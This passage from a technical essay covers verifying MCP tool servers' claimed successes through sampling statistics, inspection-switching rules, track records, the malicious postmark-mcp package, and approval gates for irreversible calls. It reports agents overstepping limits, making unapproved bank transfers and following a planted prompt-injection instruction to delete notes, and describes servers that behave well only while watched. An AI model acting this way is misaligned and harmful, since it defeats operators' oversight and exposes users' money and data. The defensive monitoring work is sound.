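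Combining the detector with the checks makes the estimate more precise. The checks alone give 0.60% with a margin of ±0.34 percentage points. The combined method narrows the margin to about ±0.23, which would take about 4,500 checks without the detector. The margin is narrower because it depends mainly on how often the detector and the check disagree, which happened in only 5 of the 2,000 calls. The estimate would be unbiased even with a poor detector, as long as the operator draws the sample at random and doesn't use it to train the detector.

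However, a poor detector can widen the margin of error. If the detector had flagged 8 of the 12 mismatches and also 17 correct calls, the margin would be ±0.45, which is worse than ignoring the detector. Later versions of the method multiply the flag rates by a weight λ between 0 and 1. In this case λ should be about 0.3, which reduces the margin to ±0.30. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate stays unbiased for any λ chosen in advance. Choosing λ from the same checks that produce the estimate is riskier. In the experiments of *No Free Lunch* (2025), intervals made that way contained the true value less often than intervals from checks alone.

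All these margins rely on the textbook approximation, which is rough when there are only a dozen mismatches. On the card-fraud data, the basic combined method's intervals contained the true rate 92.1% of the time, the same as the intervals from plain random sampling.

Good detectors may be hard to find because false replies can look just like true ones. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* describes a detector that needs only the sequence of calls, which a gateway log contains. It reached an AUROC of 0.95 in AppWorld, but that was for separating agents that falsely claimed success from agents that admitted failure, which is easier than finding false successes among real ones. A detector might do better with faults that leave traces in the log, such as errors inside successful replies or commands with unusual quotation marks.

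### Rules for checking more or less

Factories don't inspect every delivery equally closely. The Department of Defense's 1989 standard has three levels of inspection, called reduced, normal and tightened, and gives rules for switching between them:

| Change | Condition |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Inspectors reject 2 lots out of 5 or fewer in a row |
| Tightened to normal | They accept 5 lots in a row |
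| Normal to reduced | They have accepted at least 10 lots in a row with few defects in the samples, and production is steady |
| Reduced to normal | They reject a lot, or production becomes irregular |
| Tightened to stopped | They have rejected 5 lots under tightened inspection |

After a stop, sampling resumes at the tightened level, and only once the supplier has corrected the fault. The standard can cover data, records and administrative procedures, among other things, so it is reasonable to apply it to tool calls. A lot could be one day's logged successes for one tool and version, and an outage or a sudden rise in traffic would count as irregular production. Stopping would mean that the gateway checks every effect instead of relying on the server's responses, until somebody has fixed the cause.

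These rules react quickly to large changes and slowly to small ones. Suppose the program checks 60 calls a day and rejects any day with a mismatch. If p jumps to 5%, it rejects about 95% of days, and tightened checking starts almost at once. If p is 0.5%, it rejects 26% of days, and the chance of two rejections in any given five-day period is about 39%. If p is 0.05%, that chance is below 1%.

Skip-lot sampling saves more effort. After a long run of accepted lots, inspectors examine only some lots, chosen at random, and return to examining every lot when they reject one. For a tool server, this would mean days without any checks, and an outage on one of those days would go unnoticed. Skipping saves little when each check costs a cent, but it makes more sense when somebody has to phone a supplier for each check.

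The Department of Defense (1996) later issued *MIL-STD-1916* to move suppliers from finding defects to preventing them. Under the standard, a single defective item in a sample is enough to hold back the lot and start corrective action. This rule suits tool servers, where one confirmed mismatch often leads to a bug that a programmer can fix. The standard also has a version for continuous production without lots, which fits a steady stream of calls. Inspection tightens when inspectors find two defective items within five times the normal sample size. It returns to normal only after the supplier has corrected the cause and a similar run of inspections has found no defects.

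The switching rules set how many calls to check but don't estimate p. An operator who uses them should still record each day's selection rate, because days with tightened checking would otherwise count too heavily in the average. The 1989 standard is unsuitable where the acceptable defect rate is below 0.01%, as it may well be for payments.

### Rare large errors and servers that expect inspection

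A low average error rate can hide a rare fault that costs more than all the others combined. Suppose 0.5% of calls leave a wrong amount in the ledger, at a cost of $10 each, and one call in 100,000 sends $50,000 to the wrong account. The common fault costs an average of $0.05 per call and the rare one $0.50, but 3,000 random checks have only a 3% chance of including the rare fault. Auditors often select payments with probability proportional to their logged amount. This makes them more likely to catch faults in large payments, but doesn't help them catch a rare fault that turns a small payment into a large one.

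The estimate also depends on the server behaving the same whether or not anyone checks. Selecting calls after the response is logged helps, because the server has already acted by then. But a server built to deceive may still work correctly only on test accounts or during its first month. If checks always come a minute after the call, it can make the change correctly and undo it an hour later. The operator can counter this by rereading some records at a random later time. If the checks run through the server itself, it can delay the real change until a check requests the record.

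Random checks limit how often a server can falsify responses without being caught. If the gateway checks a random 1% of calls and the checks are reliable, a server that falsifies 300 responses has about a 5% chance of going undetected. But a server that falsifies only one has a 99% chance, even if that response is for the largest payment it ever handles.

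## How much should a server's clean record count?

A server's track record consists of the results of state checks. Suppose an accounts department has used the same server for `update_invoice` for a year, and the gateway's log shows 50,000 successes. A server with a divergence rate of 5% could have produced the same log, so the log alone is little reason to stop checking. If the operator compared 400 of the calls with the ledger, the server's track record covers only those 400.

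The absence of complaints is some evidence that a server's responses are accurate, but how much depends on how likely people were to notice an error. If one in a hundred differences between the logged response and the system comes to light without a check, for instance because a supplier complains, then 50,000 calls without a complaint are about as much evidence as 500 checks. If the server is sending hidden copies of emails, the lack of complaints is no evidence, because nobody would notice. The operator seldom knows which case applies, so it is safer to count only the checks.

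### Updating the estimate

Bayesian updating combines the checks with what the operator believed beforehand, called the prior. For a rate such as p, the usual prior is a Beta distribution, which treats the belief as if it came from earlier checks. Let a be the number of mismatches in these imaginary checks and b the number of matches. If n real checks then find k mismatches, the new estimate is

p = (a + k) / (a + b + n)

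Suppose the server's origin suggests a rate of about 1%, and the operator gives this guess the weight of 100 checks, so a is 1 and b is 99. The estimate then develops like this:

| Stage | Mismatches | Matches | Estimate of p | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 1 | 99 | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| After 400 clean checks | 1 | 499 | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| New version, a tenth of the checks kept | 1 | 139 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
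| After 360 clean checks of the new version | 1 | 499 | 0.2% | 0.6% |

The cost rule uses the estimate rather than the upper bound because the average loss rises in proportion to p. In the earlier example with few false alarms, checking every call broke even at about 0.15%. Checking is still worthwhile after 400 clean checks, because the estimate doesn't drop below that rate until about 580. The 3/n bound takes 2,000 clean checks to reach the same rate because it doesn't use the prior and is set at 95% confidence.

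The weight of the prior can matter more than the guess itself. Here are three operators who all start from 1%:

| Weight of the prior | After 400 clean checks | If one of the 400 was a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| 10 checks | 0.02% | 0.27% |
| 100 checks | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 checks | 0.7% | 0.8% |

A weight of 1,000 is hard to defend when nobody has measured divergence rates by type of server. With a weight of 10, a few hundred clean checks make the server look almost perfect. A weight of 100 is a compromise, and an operator should try other values to see whether the decision changes.

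Keeping a tenth of the checks after an update is also a judgement. It gives the same estimate as assuming a 64% chance that the new version behaves like an unfamiliar server and a 36% chance that it behaves like the old one. If a programmer reads the changes and puts the chance that it behaves like an unfamiliar server at 5%, the estimate falls to 0.24%.

Some reputation systems discount old evidence continually, not only after an update. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), a study of language models that negotiate with each other, adapts a Beta reputation system by Jøsang and Ismail. After each round, a program multiplies the earlier evidence by a forgetting factor γ and adds the new evidence. If an operator did this after every check, the record could never count for more than 1/(1 − γ) checks. With γ = 0.99 that is 100 checks, so the estimate in the example could never fall below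 0.5%. The paper's trust scores stay between 1/12 and 11/12. That range may be good enough for choosing a negotiating partner, but it is far too coarse for rates near 0.2%.

The discount should apply to the checks but not to the prior. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026), which scores AI agents in a group, shrinks both counts by the same factor. For the invoice server, a factor of a tenth would turn 1 mismatch and 499 matches into 0.1 and 49.9. The estimated mismatch rate would still be 0.2%, so the new version would start with the old version's estimate, only with less certainty.

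That paper also counts failures more heavily than successes, so that trust falls faster than it rises. With a weight of 3, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.75. This weighting is reasonable for deciding which agents to work with, but the score no longer estimates p. A server with a true failure rate of 0.5% would appear to fail about 1.5% of the time, and applying the cost rule to that figure would lead to checks that aren't worth making.

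### The postmark-mcp package

Postmark delivers email for other companies' software. In 2025 it had an official MCP server on GitHub but had not published one on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. That September, a developer with the username phanpak took the official code and published it on npm as `postmark-mcp`. The early releases sent emails as they should, but version 1.0.16 added a line that blind-copied outgoing emails to the developer. Koi Security, which sells protection against such packages, discovered the change.

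Published accounts disagree about how long the package was clean. Koi Security warns that a tool can be legitimate "for months" before it turns malicious. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) dates version 1.0.0 to 15 September and version 1.0.18 to no later than 17 September. The Hacker News also dates version 1.0.16 to 17 September, so the clean releases cover about two days. Koi Security counts fifteen of them, from 1.0.0 to 1.0.15, but there would be sixteen if every number was published. The package was gone from npm by 25 September, and OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, listed it as malicious the next day.

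Koi Security reported 1,500 downloads a week, and The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* repeated this as a regular rate. The package was on npm for about ten days, so 1,500 is probably the count for a single week, which fits the total of 1,643 given by The Hacker News. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* mentions 15,000 users, which looks like a slip. It says about 20% of them were active, or 300 organisations, but 20% of 15,000 is 3,000. Koi Security admits that the 300 is a guess, and nobody seems to have established how many organisations lost emails.

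"Every email" is a slight exaggeration too. The code of version 1.0.18, which Snyk published in full, has two tools for sending mail. `sendEmail` adds the blind copy, but the tool for templated emails doesn't.

After each email, `sendEmail` returned "Email sent successfully!" with the message's identifier, recipient and subject. All of that was true, so a gateway's log would have shown nothing unusual. Most of the obvious state checks would have passed as well:

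| Check after a call to `sendEmail` | Result with version 1.0.16 |
|---|---|
| Postmark has a message with this identifier and the status "Sent" | Pass |
| The number of messages equals the number of calls | Pass |
| The email is in the customer's mailbox | Pass |
| The message's full list of recipients equals the addresses in the request | Fail |

Counting messages would not have revealed the copy, because an email to several recipients counts as one message, according to Postmark's *Messages API*. The API also lists each message's recipients, including blind copies. An operator could therefore have found the theft by looking up each email once, using separate credentials and without going through the package. The check has to require that the recipients match the requested ones exactly, because the customer's address was also on the list and a check for that address alone would have passed.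 Postmark keeps message details for 45 days by default, so the operator could also have checked emails already sent.

An operator who had checked 400 times whether the email was sent would have had an accurate clean record, but it would not have covered the recipients. Even 400 checks of the recipients would not have predicted version 1.0.16, which raised the divergence rate of `sendEmail` from about zero to 100%. The tenth rule would have raised the estimate to only 0.7%. The reset is useful mainly because it prompts new checks. Koi Security guesses that a typical user sent 10 to 50 emails a day. With random checks of 1% of them, an average of 100 emails, or two to ten days' worth, would have gone out before the first check. If the gateway had compared the recipients after every call following an update, it would have raised the alarm at the first email, too late to protect that email but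 in time to protect later ones.

Many users probably didn't notice the update. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) calls it common practice to run the latest version. Users who did so began leaking emails without knowing it. A user who had pinned version 1.0.15 would have been safe. Removing the package from npm didn't help users who already had the bad version, because installed copies keep running.

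The same thing can happen to packages whose authors are honest. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) reconstructs 12 attacks between 2018 and 2026 in which somebody used stolen credentials to publish a total of 41 malicious releases of existing packages. In November 2025 one such campaign reached the MCP server of Postman, an unrelated company that makes tools for testing web interfaces. OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025) lists versions 2.4.10 to 2.4.12 as malicious. The real author's good record is no evidence about a release that somebody else published.

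### Watching what a server does

A clean record can also include what a server does on the machine while it runs. MCPShield, which Zhou and colleagues published in February 2026, collects such evidence in three stages:

1. **Probing before use.** A language model reads each tool's description and invents test calls without real data, by default four per tool. The model then compares the results with the description. If too many look wrong or malicious, MCPShield rejects the server.
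2. **Isolated execution.** The server runs in a sandbox, a closed environment in which it can reach only approved files and network addresses. The sandbox blocks everything else and records what the server reads, writes and contacts. A model looks for suspicious actions among the permitted ones.
3. **Periodic review.** After the first five calls, a model compares the latest records with the early ones after every third call. It rates the change from 1 to 5, and a high score leads to rejection. The model's instructions tell it that a change alone is not malicious.

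In the tests with 76 malicious servers, MCPShield raised the average share of attacks that agents withstood from 10.05% to 95.30%. In one set of tests, the server behaved well at first and switched to malicious tools between the fifth and fifteenth call. No agent withstood this without MCPShield, but Zhou and colleagues report that agents using it withstood 78.5% to 97.5% of these attacks, depending on the model. The sandbox contributed most for five of the six models, and the periodic review added between 1 and 27 percentage points.

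These results are impressive, but a malicious server could wait longer than 15 calls. The false alarm rate also varies a lot between models. MCPShield rejected 2.4% of the harmless servers with GPT-4o mini and 29.4% with Qwen3-235B.

The tests work fully only when the operator runs the server on its own machines, where the operator can isolate and observe the server in a sandbox. If the server is remote, the operator can only make the test calls and compare the replies. Zhou and colleagues leave better support for remote servers to future work.

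MCPShield would probably have missed the change in `postmark-mcp`, even on the user's own machine. Its periodic review looks for signals such as a new network address, a new file or a rise in errors. Version 1.0.16 contacted Postmark just as version 1.0.15 had, and the blind copy was inside the request, so the review would have found nothing unusual unless the sandbox recorded the contents of requests. Comparing the recipients at Postmark would have caught the blind copy easily, but it wouldn't have revealed a server that copied passwords from the user's disk. A sandbox can block that copying, so an operator who installs community packages has good reason to use both a sandbox and the check at Postmark.

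### When a record should lapse

A security audit has the same weakness as a record of checks. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) points out that a server may behave quite differently after its audit, because MCP has no way to pin a tool's description to a version. The operator therefore needs rules for discarding old evidence. The shares in this table are rough judgements, since nobody seems to have tested such rules on tool servers:

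| Event | Why the old checks may no longer apply | Share to keep |
|---|---|---|
| New version, changes unread | Any part of the code may differ | A tenth |
| New version, changes read | Only the changed parts differ | Most, if the tool's own code is the same |
| New owner or publisher | Skill and intentions may differ | None |
| Wider permissions | The server can now do things it could never do before | All for the old actions, none for the new |
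| New backend, such as an upgraded ledger | The same request may have a different effect | A tenth |
| Outage | Queues may be stuck, or the server may have restarted with old settings | All, but only after a new run of clean checks |
| Long disuse | Changes may have gone unnoticed | Half for every three months |

Checks made before an outage are still evidence of how the server works in normal operation, which will presumably return. After the outage, the operator can check every call until, say, 60 in a row are clean, which makes a fault rate above 5% unlikely.

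The gateway must detect these events itself because it can't rely on the server to report them. In its code, `postmark-mcp` 1.0.18 reports its version to clients as 1.0.0. A gateway that relied on this number would have missed the update and kept the old record. A hash of the installed files is much safer. For remote servers, the gateway can monitor the address, the tool definitions and the registry entry. Kraishan found that servers with silent changes in the registry had about three times the odds of a serious security weakness. Such a change is therefore a reason to drop old checks and start again with a higher prior.

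Many remote servers disappear before anyone can build a record of them. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, searched the public internet for MCP servers four times in July 2026. Of the 464 servers that responded on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) were unreachable on 24 July. Padilla attributes this to short-lived installations such as previews, automated tests and programs on developers' laptops. A vendor's official server should last much longer, and the remote servers in *MCPEvol-Bench* disappeared far more slowly.

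Still, a web address is an unreliable way to identify which server a track record belongs to. The same faulty code can return under a new address, and on a shared hosting platform somebody else might take over the old one. If an address reappears after an absence, the operator should confirm who runs it before counting any earlier checks.

A server's long life isn't a sign of quality either. Of the 41 servers that Padilla's scan rated as critical risks on 21 July, 9 (22%) had disappeared three days later, about half the rate for the other servers.

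### Small payments and large ones

Suppose a payment server has passed 10,000 checks, all on payments under $100. With the prior above, the estimated divergence rate is 1/10,100, or about 0.01%. The agent now wants to pay a $50,000 invoice. If a false response means losing the money, relying on the log costs $5 on average, so a phone call to the supplier that costs $20 in staff time doesn't seem worthwhile.

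The calculation assumes that large payments go wrong as often as small ones. That may be false even for an honest server. For example, banks often require a second approval above a certain amount, and a carelessly written server might report success as soon as it submits the payment. None of the 10,000 checks would have tested this.

If the server may be adversarial, the assumption fails completely, because the amount determines whether cheating is profitable. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that whoever runs the server is waiting to divert a large payment. Such a person would handle every small payment correctly, so the 10,000 clean checks are equally likely whether the operator is honest or dishonest. The chance therefore stays at 1 in 1,000, and another 10,000 checks on small payments wouldn't change it. The average loss from this risk alone is $50, so the phone call is worth making.

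A clean record can even make the server slightly more suspect. If honest servers of this kind have a divergence rate of 0.2%, an honest one has only a 45% chance of passing 400 checks in a row, while a careful cheat always passes. After 400 clean checks, the probability that the server is a cheat therefore rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 450.

Reputation systems that punish failures heavily don't solve this problem. *DynaTrust* (2026) describes a defence against AI agents that behave well at first and turn malicious later. One clearly malicious act can destroy most of an agent's trust, and recovery takes a long run of good behaviour. This limits the damage when an attacker needs many bad acts, as the developer of `postmark-mcp` did, but it doesn't help against an attacker who needs only one.

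The operator can keep separate records for different payment sizes, tools and permissions, so that only checks on large payments count towards the record for large payments. If there are only three large payments a year, a useful record will never form, so the operator has to treat each one as if the server were new.

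## How should reversibility and stakes decide which calls to check?

An operator who treats every $50,000 payment as if the server were new will want to check each one, but a check after the payment may come too late. If the money went to a stranger's account, reading the bank's records a minute later will show the loss but won't reverse it. A wrong amount in the ledger, by contrast, does no harm in that minute. So the operator must decide when to check as well as how often, and the timing depends on whether anyone can still undo the effect.

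### Before the call or after it

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts tool calls into five classes by what someone can restore after the call succeeds. The examples and the last column of this table are illustrations and not part of its scheme.

| Class | Meaning | Example | Where most of the effort belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside changes | Reading an invoice | Nowhere, unless a later action depends on the reading |
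| R1, restorable | Somebody saved the old state, the agent can write it back, and no outsider has seen the change | Correcting an amount in a ledger that keeps old versions | After the call |
| R2, compensable | A further action leads to an acceptable state at a known, limited cost | Placing an order that the buyer can cancel for a fixed fee | After the call, before the deadline for cancelling |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside organisation or unlimited effort | Changing access rights | Before the call |
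| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | Emailing a customer list to an outsider | Before the call |

Checking the system after a call is most useful when an error is easy to repair now and expensive to repair later. Suppose the agent updates a supplier's bank details and the tool server stores the wrong account number. Correcting the record costs almost nothing before the next payment, but afterward the company may have lost $50,000. A check before the payment could therefore save close to $50,000, even though the write itself is fully reversible.

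*Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that only changes to the tools make it easier to undo actions such as sending an email, for example a new function for cancelling them or a workflow that puts the irreversible step last. A better model or prompt can't make an email recallable, but a mail tool that holds each message for ten minutes leaves time to check the outgoing queue and stop it.

### What to do before an irreversible call

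The simplest precaution is to read the system first. Before the agent pays INV-2207, a program can confirm that the ledger lists the amount as 1,240.50, that the account number belongs to the supplier, and that no payment for this invoice exists yet. Before any money is sent, these reads also catch earlier calls that were logged as successful but failed.

A dry run goes further by having the tool report what it would do, such as which files it would delete, without doing it. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, give the example of an agent that books a trip on a budget of 1,500 euros. To save time, it books a flight for 900 and a hotel for 700 in parallel. Both calls succeed, but the total is 100 euros over budget. The agent cancels the hotel but can't get a refund for the flight. Getting both price quotes first would have exposed the problem. Failing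 that, the agent could have placed a hold that expires automatically, which some booking systems offer.

A tool server writes both the preview and the reply, so a faulty or dishonest server can preview one thing and do another. A hold that the agent's operator can confirm with the airline is better evidence than a preview. If the operator controls the database, a program like EffectMatch can inspect the real change before making it final.

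The remaining option is approval by a person. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *When Neither Side Confirms* that 90% of destructive tools in a sample from MCP's official registry have no confirmation step on the server. Of 41 popular open-source programs and toolkits that connect agents to such servers, 32 have no approval step by default, so developers on each side seem to expect the other to add one.

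Some tools require the argument `confirm=true`, but the model can supply it, so it doesn't show that anyone approved the call. Yao and colleagues asked five low-cost models to delete one note from a list, and planted an instruction in the list to delete another. On a server that required the argument, the models set it in 127 of 169 attempts at the planted deletion, even though the planted text didn't mention it. One model never attempted the planted deletion. Approval has to come from outside the model, through a prompt that the gateway or the agent program controls.

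Approval is probably best kept for a small number of calls, because people who see too many prompts may stop reading them. Yao and colleagues paired the destructive tools with 25 applications and found no enforced approval in 60.7% of the pairs. If every application asked about each tool that isn't labelled read-only or non-destructive, this would drop to 5.4%, but applications would also ask about harmless tools in 82.6% of pairs, compared with 32.5% now. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, so they hadn't simply stopped watching.

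A gate can also block every call that can't be undone. The gate in *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) searches for a sequence of calls that would undo the proposed action and scores the sequence from 0 to 1 by its weakest step. It blocks the action if the score is below 0.80. In tests with six models in three simulated customer-service domains, average task scores rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations. Half of those were in the airline domain, where the four weaker models improved and the two stronger ones got worse. In retail, the score of one of the stronger models fell from 0.383 to 0.173. Task scores don't measure prevented harm, so the gate may have been more useful than these results suggest. But a gate that blocks every irreversible call would stop an accounts department from paying its suppliers.

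### What a later check can still do

A check after an irreversible act can still limit the damage. Checking the recipients of one email sent through `postmark-mcp` would not have recalled it, but would have protected all later emails.

Checking can also prevent a duplicate payment. Trofimov and Novikov point out that when a payment's outcome is unknown, a program can repeat it, carry on as if it had worked, or refund it, but each option is a guess. Repeating it may pay the supplier twice, carrying on may leave the supplier unpaid, and refunding a payment that never happened gives money away. This matters because MCP clients have to resend a request after losing the response. Looking up the payment at the bank first avoids having to guess.

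Undoing an agent's action can also cause damage. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let another writer change a different paragraph, and then restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. This erased the other writer's work in all four test files. A merge that removed only the agent's edit preserved that work. When both had changed the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for someone to resolve the conflict. The equivalent for the ledger is to restore the old amount only if the row still holds the amount the agent wrote.

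A false alarm can lead to the same damage, because an agent that is told its correct work is wrong may try to fix it. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tests agents with such false accusations. With GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, a gate that intercepted irreversible calls cut damaging over-correction by about 72%. So after a mismatch, the gateway should read the system again before it lets the agent roll anything back.

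### Sorting calls with MCP's labels

To apply any of this, the gateway has to know what kind of call it is handling. MCP lets a server attach four labels to each tool, called annotations. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol explained them in a blog post in March 2026:

| Label | Question it answers | Value if the server gives none |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No |
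| `destructiveHint` | If it changes something, can it destroy or overwrite instead of only adding? | Yes |
| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat the call with the same arguments? | No |
| `openWorldHint` | Does the tool deal with outside parties? | Yes |

The defaults are cautious, so a tool without labels is treated as one that may destroy something, may repeat its effect if called again and may reach outsiders. All four labels are only hints. A server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files, so clients must treat the labels as untrusted unless they trust the server. The maintainers suggest using labels from trusted servers to decide when to ask for confirmation, and using firm controls such as sandboxes wherever a guarantee is needed.

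None of the labels means "irreversible". The maintainers advise authors to mark operations that only add something as non-destructive. Sending an email only adds a message, so an honest author could well label a mail tool non-destructive, even though nobody can take the email back. A gateway that checks only `destructiveHint` would let the email through. Combining the labels works better. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, asks for approval unless a tool is labelled non-destructive and also either read-only or without outside contact. The destructive label made no difference in 39 of the other programs that Yao and colleagues examined.

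Many servers don't supply useful labels either. In July 2026, Trofimov and Novikov collected the labels of 98,291 tools on remote servers in the official registry. About 74% had at least one label, but 45% of the tools came from a single publisher that used a standard template. Without that publisher, the share was 52.8%. The destructive label only means something on a tool that isn't labelled read-only, and only 12.9% of the tools had a destructive label that met this condition. Waghmare and Sufi translated the labels of 481 tools into their five classes and found that the result differed from their own draft ratings for 118 tools. In 20 cases, the labels would have let a call through without approval when the draft rating required it. In 41 cases, the labels would have required approval when the draft rating didn't.

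The labels haven't changed since March. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which lists the changes in the July version, doesn't mention them. The project's index of accepted and final proposals, with entries up to 17 September, contains none that would alter them. The project's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated 20 April, set up a group to discuss several drafts, including one on checks before a call. The charter also raises the question of whether labels should be able to vary between calls. Varying labels would help with a tool that runs any command, because the same tool can list a folder or erase it.

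### How many actions are irreversible?

In February 2026, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of agents' actions through its public API appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Its researchers randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from late 2025 and early 2026, and Claude classified each one from its context.

The figure gives a rough sense of scale, but operators shouldn't base a budget on it. The researchers couldn't inspect the calls by hand for privacy reasons, and Claude couldn't distinguish real actions from tests. The data covers only one provider. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where an agent may edit the same file fifty times and each edit counts as a separate call. The share is much higher for an agent that answers customers' emails. Agents have also taken on more kinds of work since the data was collected.

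The 0.8% is a share of all calls, including reads, so the share among calls that change something must be higher. Waghmare and Sufi counted tools instead of calls and rated 115 of 536 (21.5%) as irreversible, but agents may use most of those 115 rarely.

Checking even a small share of calls can be a lot of work. At 1.6 million calls a week, as at Snap, 0.8% would be 12,800 irreversible calls. A program could easily check them all, but people would need 213 hours to approve them at one minute each.

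### One day with 1,000 calls

Suppose the accounts department's agents make 1,000 calls in a day and, for simplicity, that the checks are perfect. The break-even rate is then the cost of a check divided by the avoidable loss. All figures in this example are invented.

| Kind of call | Calls | Cost of a check | Avoidable loss | Break-even rate | State checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads | 700 | – | – | – | 0 |
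| Reversible writes | 240 | $0.02 | $3 | 0.67% | 12 |
| Messages | 50 | $0.02 | $40 | 0.05% | 50 |
| Payments | 10 | $0.50 | $2,000 | 0.025% | 10 |

The reads change nothing, so they have no effect to check. If a payment depends on one of them, the program repeats that read directly in the ledger as a precondition for paying.

The operator's 600 spot checks of writes on the current version found no mismatches, which puts the divergence rate below 0.5% with 95% confidence. The break-even rate is 0.67%, so checking every write would cost more than it saves. The gateway still checks 12 of the 240 daily writes at random to detect a rise in the divergence rate. If the rate jumped to 5%, the sample would have a 46% chance of catching a mismatch on the first day and about a 95% chance within five days. One mismatch among the first 612 checks would raise the upper bound to nearly 0.8%, and the gateway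 would go back to checking every write.

Messages and payments need far lower rates before the operator can stop checking them, and the gateway checks all 60. For a message, the $40 might be the average cost of a reminder that never went out, which staff can still send today. For a payment, it might include late fees, a second payment to the same supplier, or a transfer that the bank can still recall within the hour. Preconditions and approval before the call have to guard against losses that nobody can recover.

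That makes 72 state checks for 300 changes, which cost $6.24. Checking all 300 would cost $10.80, so checking only the 72 saves $4.56 a day. Errors in the unchecked writes would cost up to $3.42 of that saving if their rate is as high as 0.5%. An operator this small could sensibly check everything instead of sorting the calls. Sorting starts to matter with a thousand times the traffic, or when a check takes up somebody's time.

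The operator could also stop checking messages once clean checks put their rate below 0.05%, and payments once clean checks put theirs below 0.025%. Since n clean checks put the rate below 3/n, messages need 6,000 clean checks and payments need 12,000. At 50 messages a day, that takes 120 days. At 10 payments a day, it takes 1,200 days, more than three years, and a new version of the server would probably arrive long before then and reset most of the record.

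Using the upper bound is cautious. An operator could instead start from a guess of 1%, give it the weight of 100 checks, and go by the best estimate. They would then need 1,900 clean checks for the messages and 3,900 for the payments, and the payments would still take more than a year. Checking every payment costs $5 a day, or $1,825 a year, which is less than the avoidable loss from one false success, so there is little reason to stop.

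Each kind of call needs its own limit. A single limit of 5% false successes across all 300 changes would allow all ten payments to be false, since 10 of 300 is 3.3%. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) found the same effect in a test of attacks on agents' tool calls. A method with an overall error limit of 10% kept errors to 2.9% but still let through every attack on the fields that mattered most.

### When somebody misjudges the stakes

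The decision about the writes depends on the estimate that a wrong ledger entry does $3 of harm on average. At $4, the break-even rate falls to 0.5%, and the 600 clean checks no longer justify checking only a sample. Nobody can estimate this average to the nearest dollar, so a decision this close should favour checking. The decision about the payments is less sensitive to the estimated loss. If their true divergence rate is 0.1%, checking them is worthwhile as long as the avoidable loss is above $500.

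Putting a call in the wrong group does more harm than an estimate that is off by a dollar. The change of bank details looks like an ordinary reversible write, but its avoidable loss is close to the full amount of the next payment. An operator who sorts calls by tool name alone may miss this if `update_supplier` changes both phone numbers and account numbers, so the rule should depend on which field the call changes.

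Even specialists find the sorting hard. Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings in the pair's own registry, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions, and chose the same class for only 75 and a higher one for 67. The reasons included different assumptions about whether outsiders might have seen a change and who could reverse it. The right class can also depend on details that no label covers. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and all three lost the text in a richer editor.

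The agent is a poor judge of stakes. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes three models that received an implausible instruction to send a bank transfer, read the account balance and made the transfer without asking anyone. In *SEAM* (2026), agents had to confirm actions on a screen after reading pages with a fact about a person that should have stopped them. When asked separately, the models recognised most of the harms they went on to carry out. But in 98.8% of the harmful runs without extended reasoning, the agent never mentioned the fact. Asking a model separately before an irreversible call might therefore catch some mistakes, though the gateway would have to ask the question and act on the answer.

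### Small calls that add up

The cost rule applies to one call at a time. This works if losses are additive and errors are independent, but it can fail badly otherwise.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulate a company with fifty purchasing agents. Each may place orders of up to $50,000, and the company can tolerate $250,000 of loss exposure a day. When a supplier announces a price rise, all the agents decide to buy at once. Every order was within its limit, yet the company's exposure exceeded its tolerance in all 300 runs and averaged 2.4 times that amount. With a thousand agents, it was 48 times the tolerance.

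Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's remedy is a shared balance. Before each order, a program outside the agents estimates how much of the order's value the company could lose after any refund, reserves that amount, and refuses the order if the total would exceed the limit. No run went over the limit. When a program instead halted the agents only after observed losses reached the limit, losses ended 3% above it if they were reported immediately and at 2.2 times the limit if they were reported late. A state check after an irreversible act has the same weakness.

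The shared balance also limits how much an attacker can take by splitting a large transfer into many small ones. An attacker who split $1.5 million this way got all of it past the per-call limits, but only $459,000 past the shared balance. However, the company lost business because the balance let through just 14% of the orders during the rush. The method also depended on estimating the losses correctly. When the price rise made refunds less likely than the program assumed, the company went over its limit in 59% of runs.

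For the accounts department, the gateway can add up the day's payments to each account and treat the total as the stake. Fifty-six payments of $900 to one supplier then get the same scrutiny as a single payment of $50,400. The stakes of writes should be added up in a similar way when one fault could affect them all. Correcting 4,000 invoices at $3 each puts $12,000 at risk, so it makes sense to run the first twenty and check every one before releasing the rest.

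### Who decides what kind of call it is?

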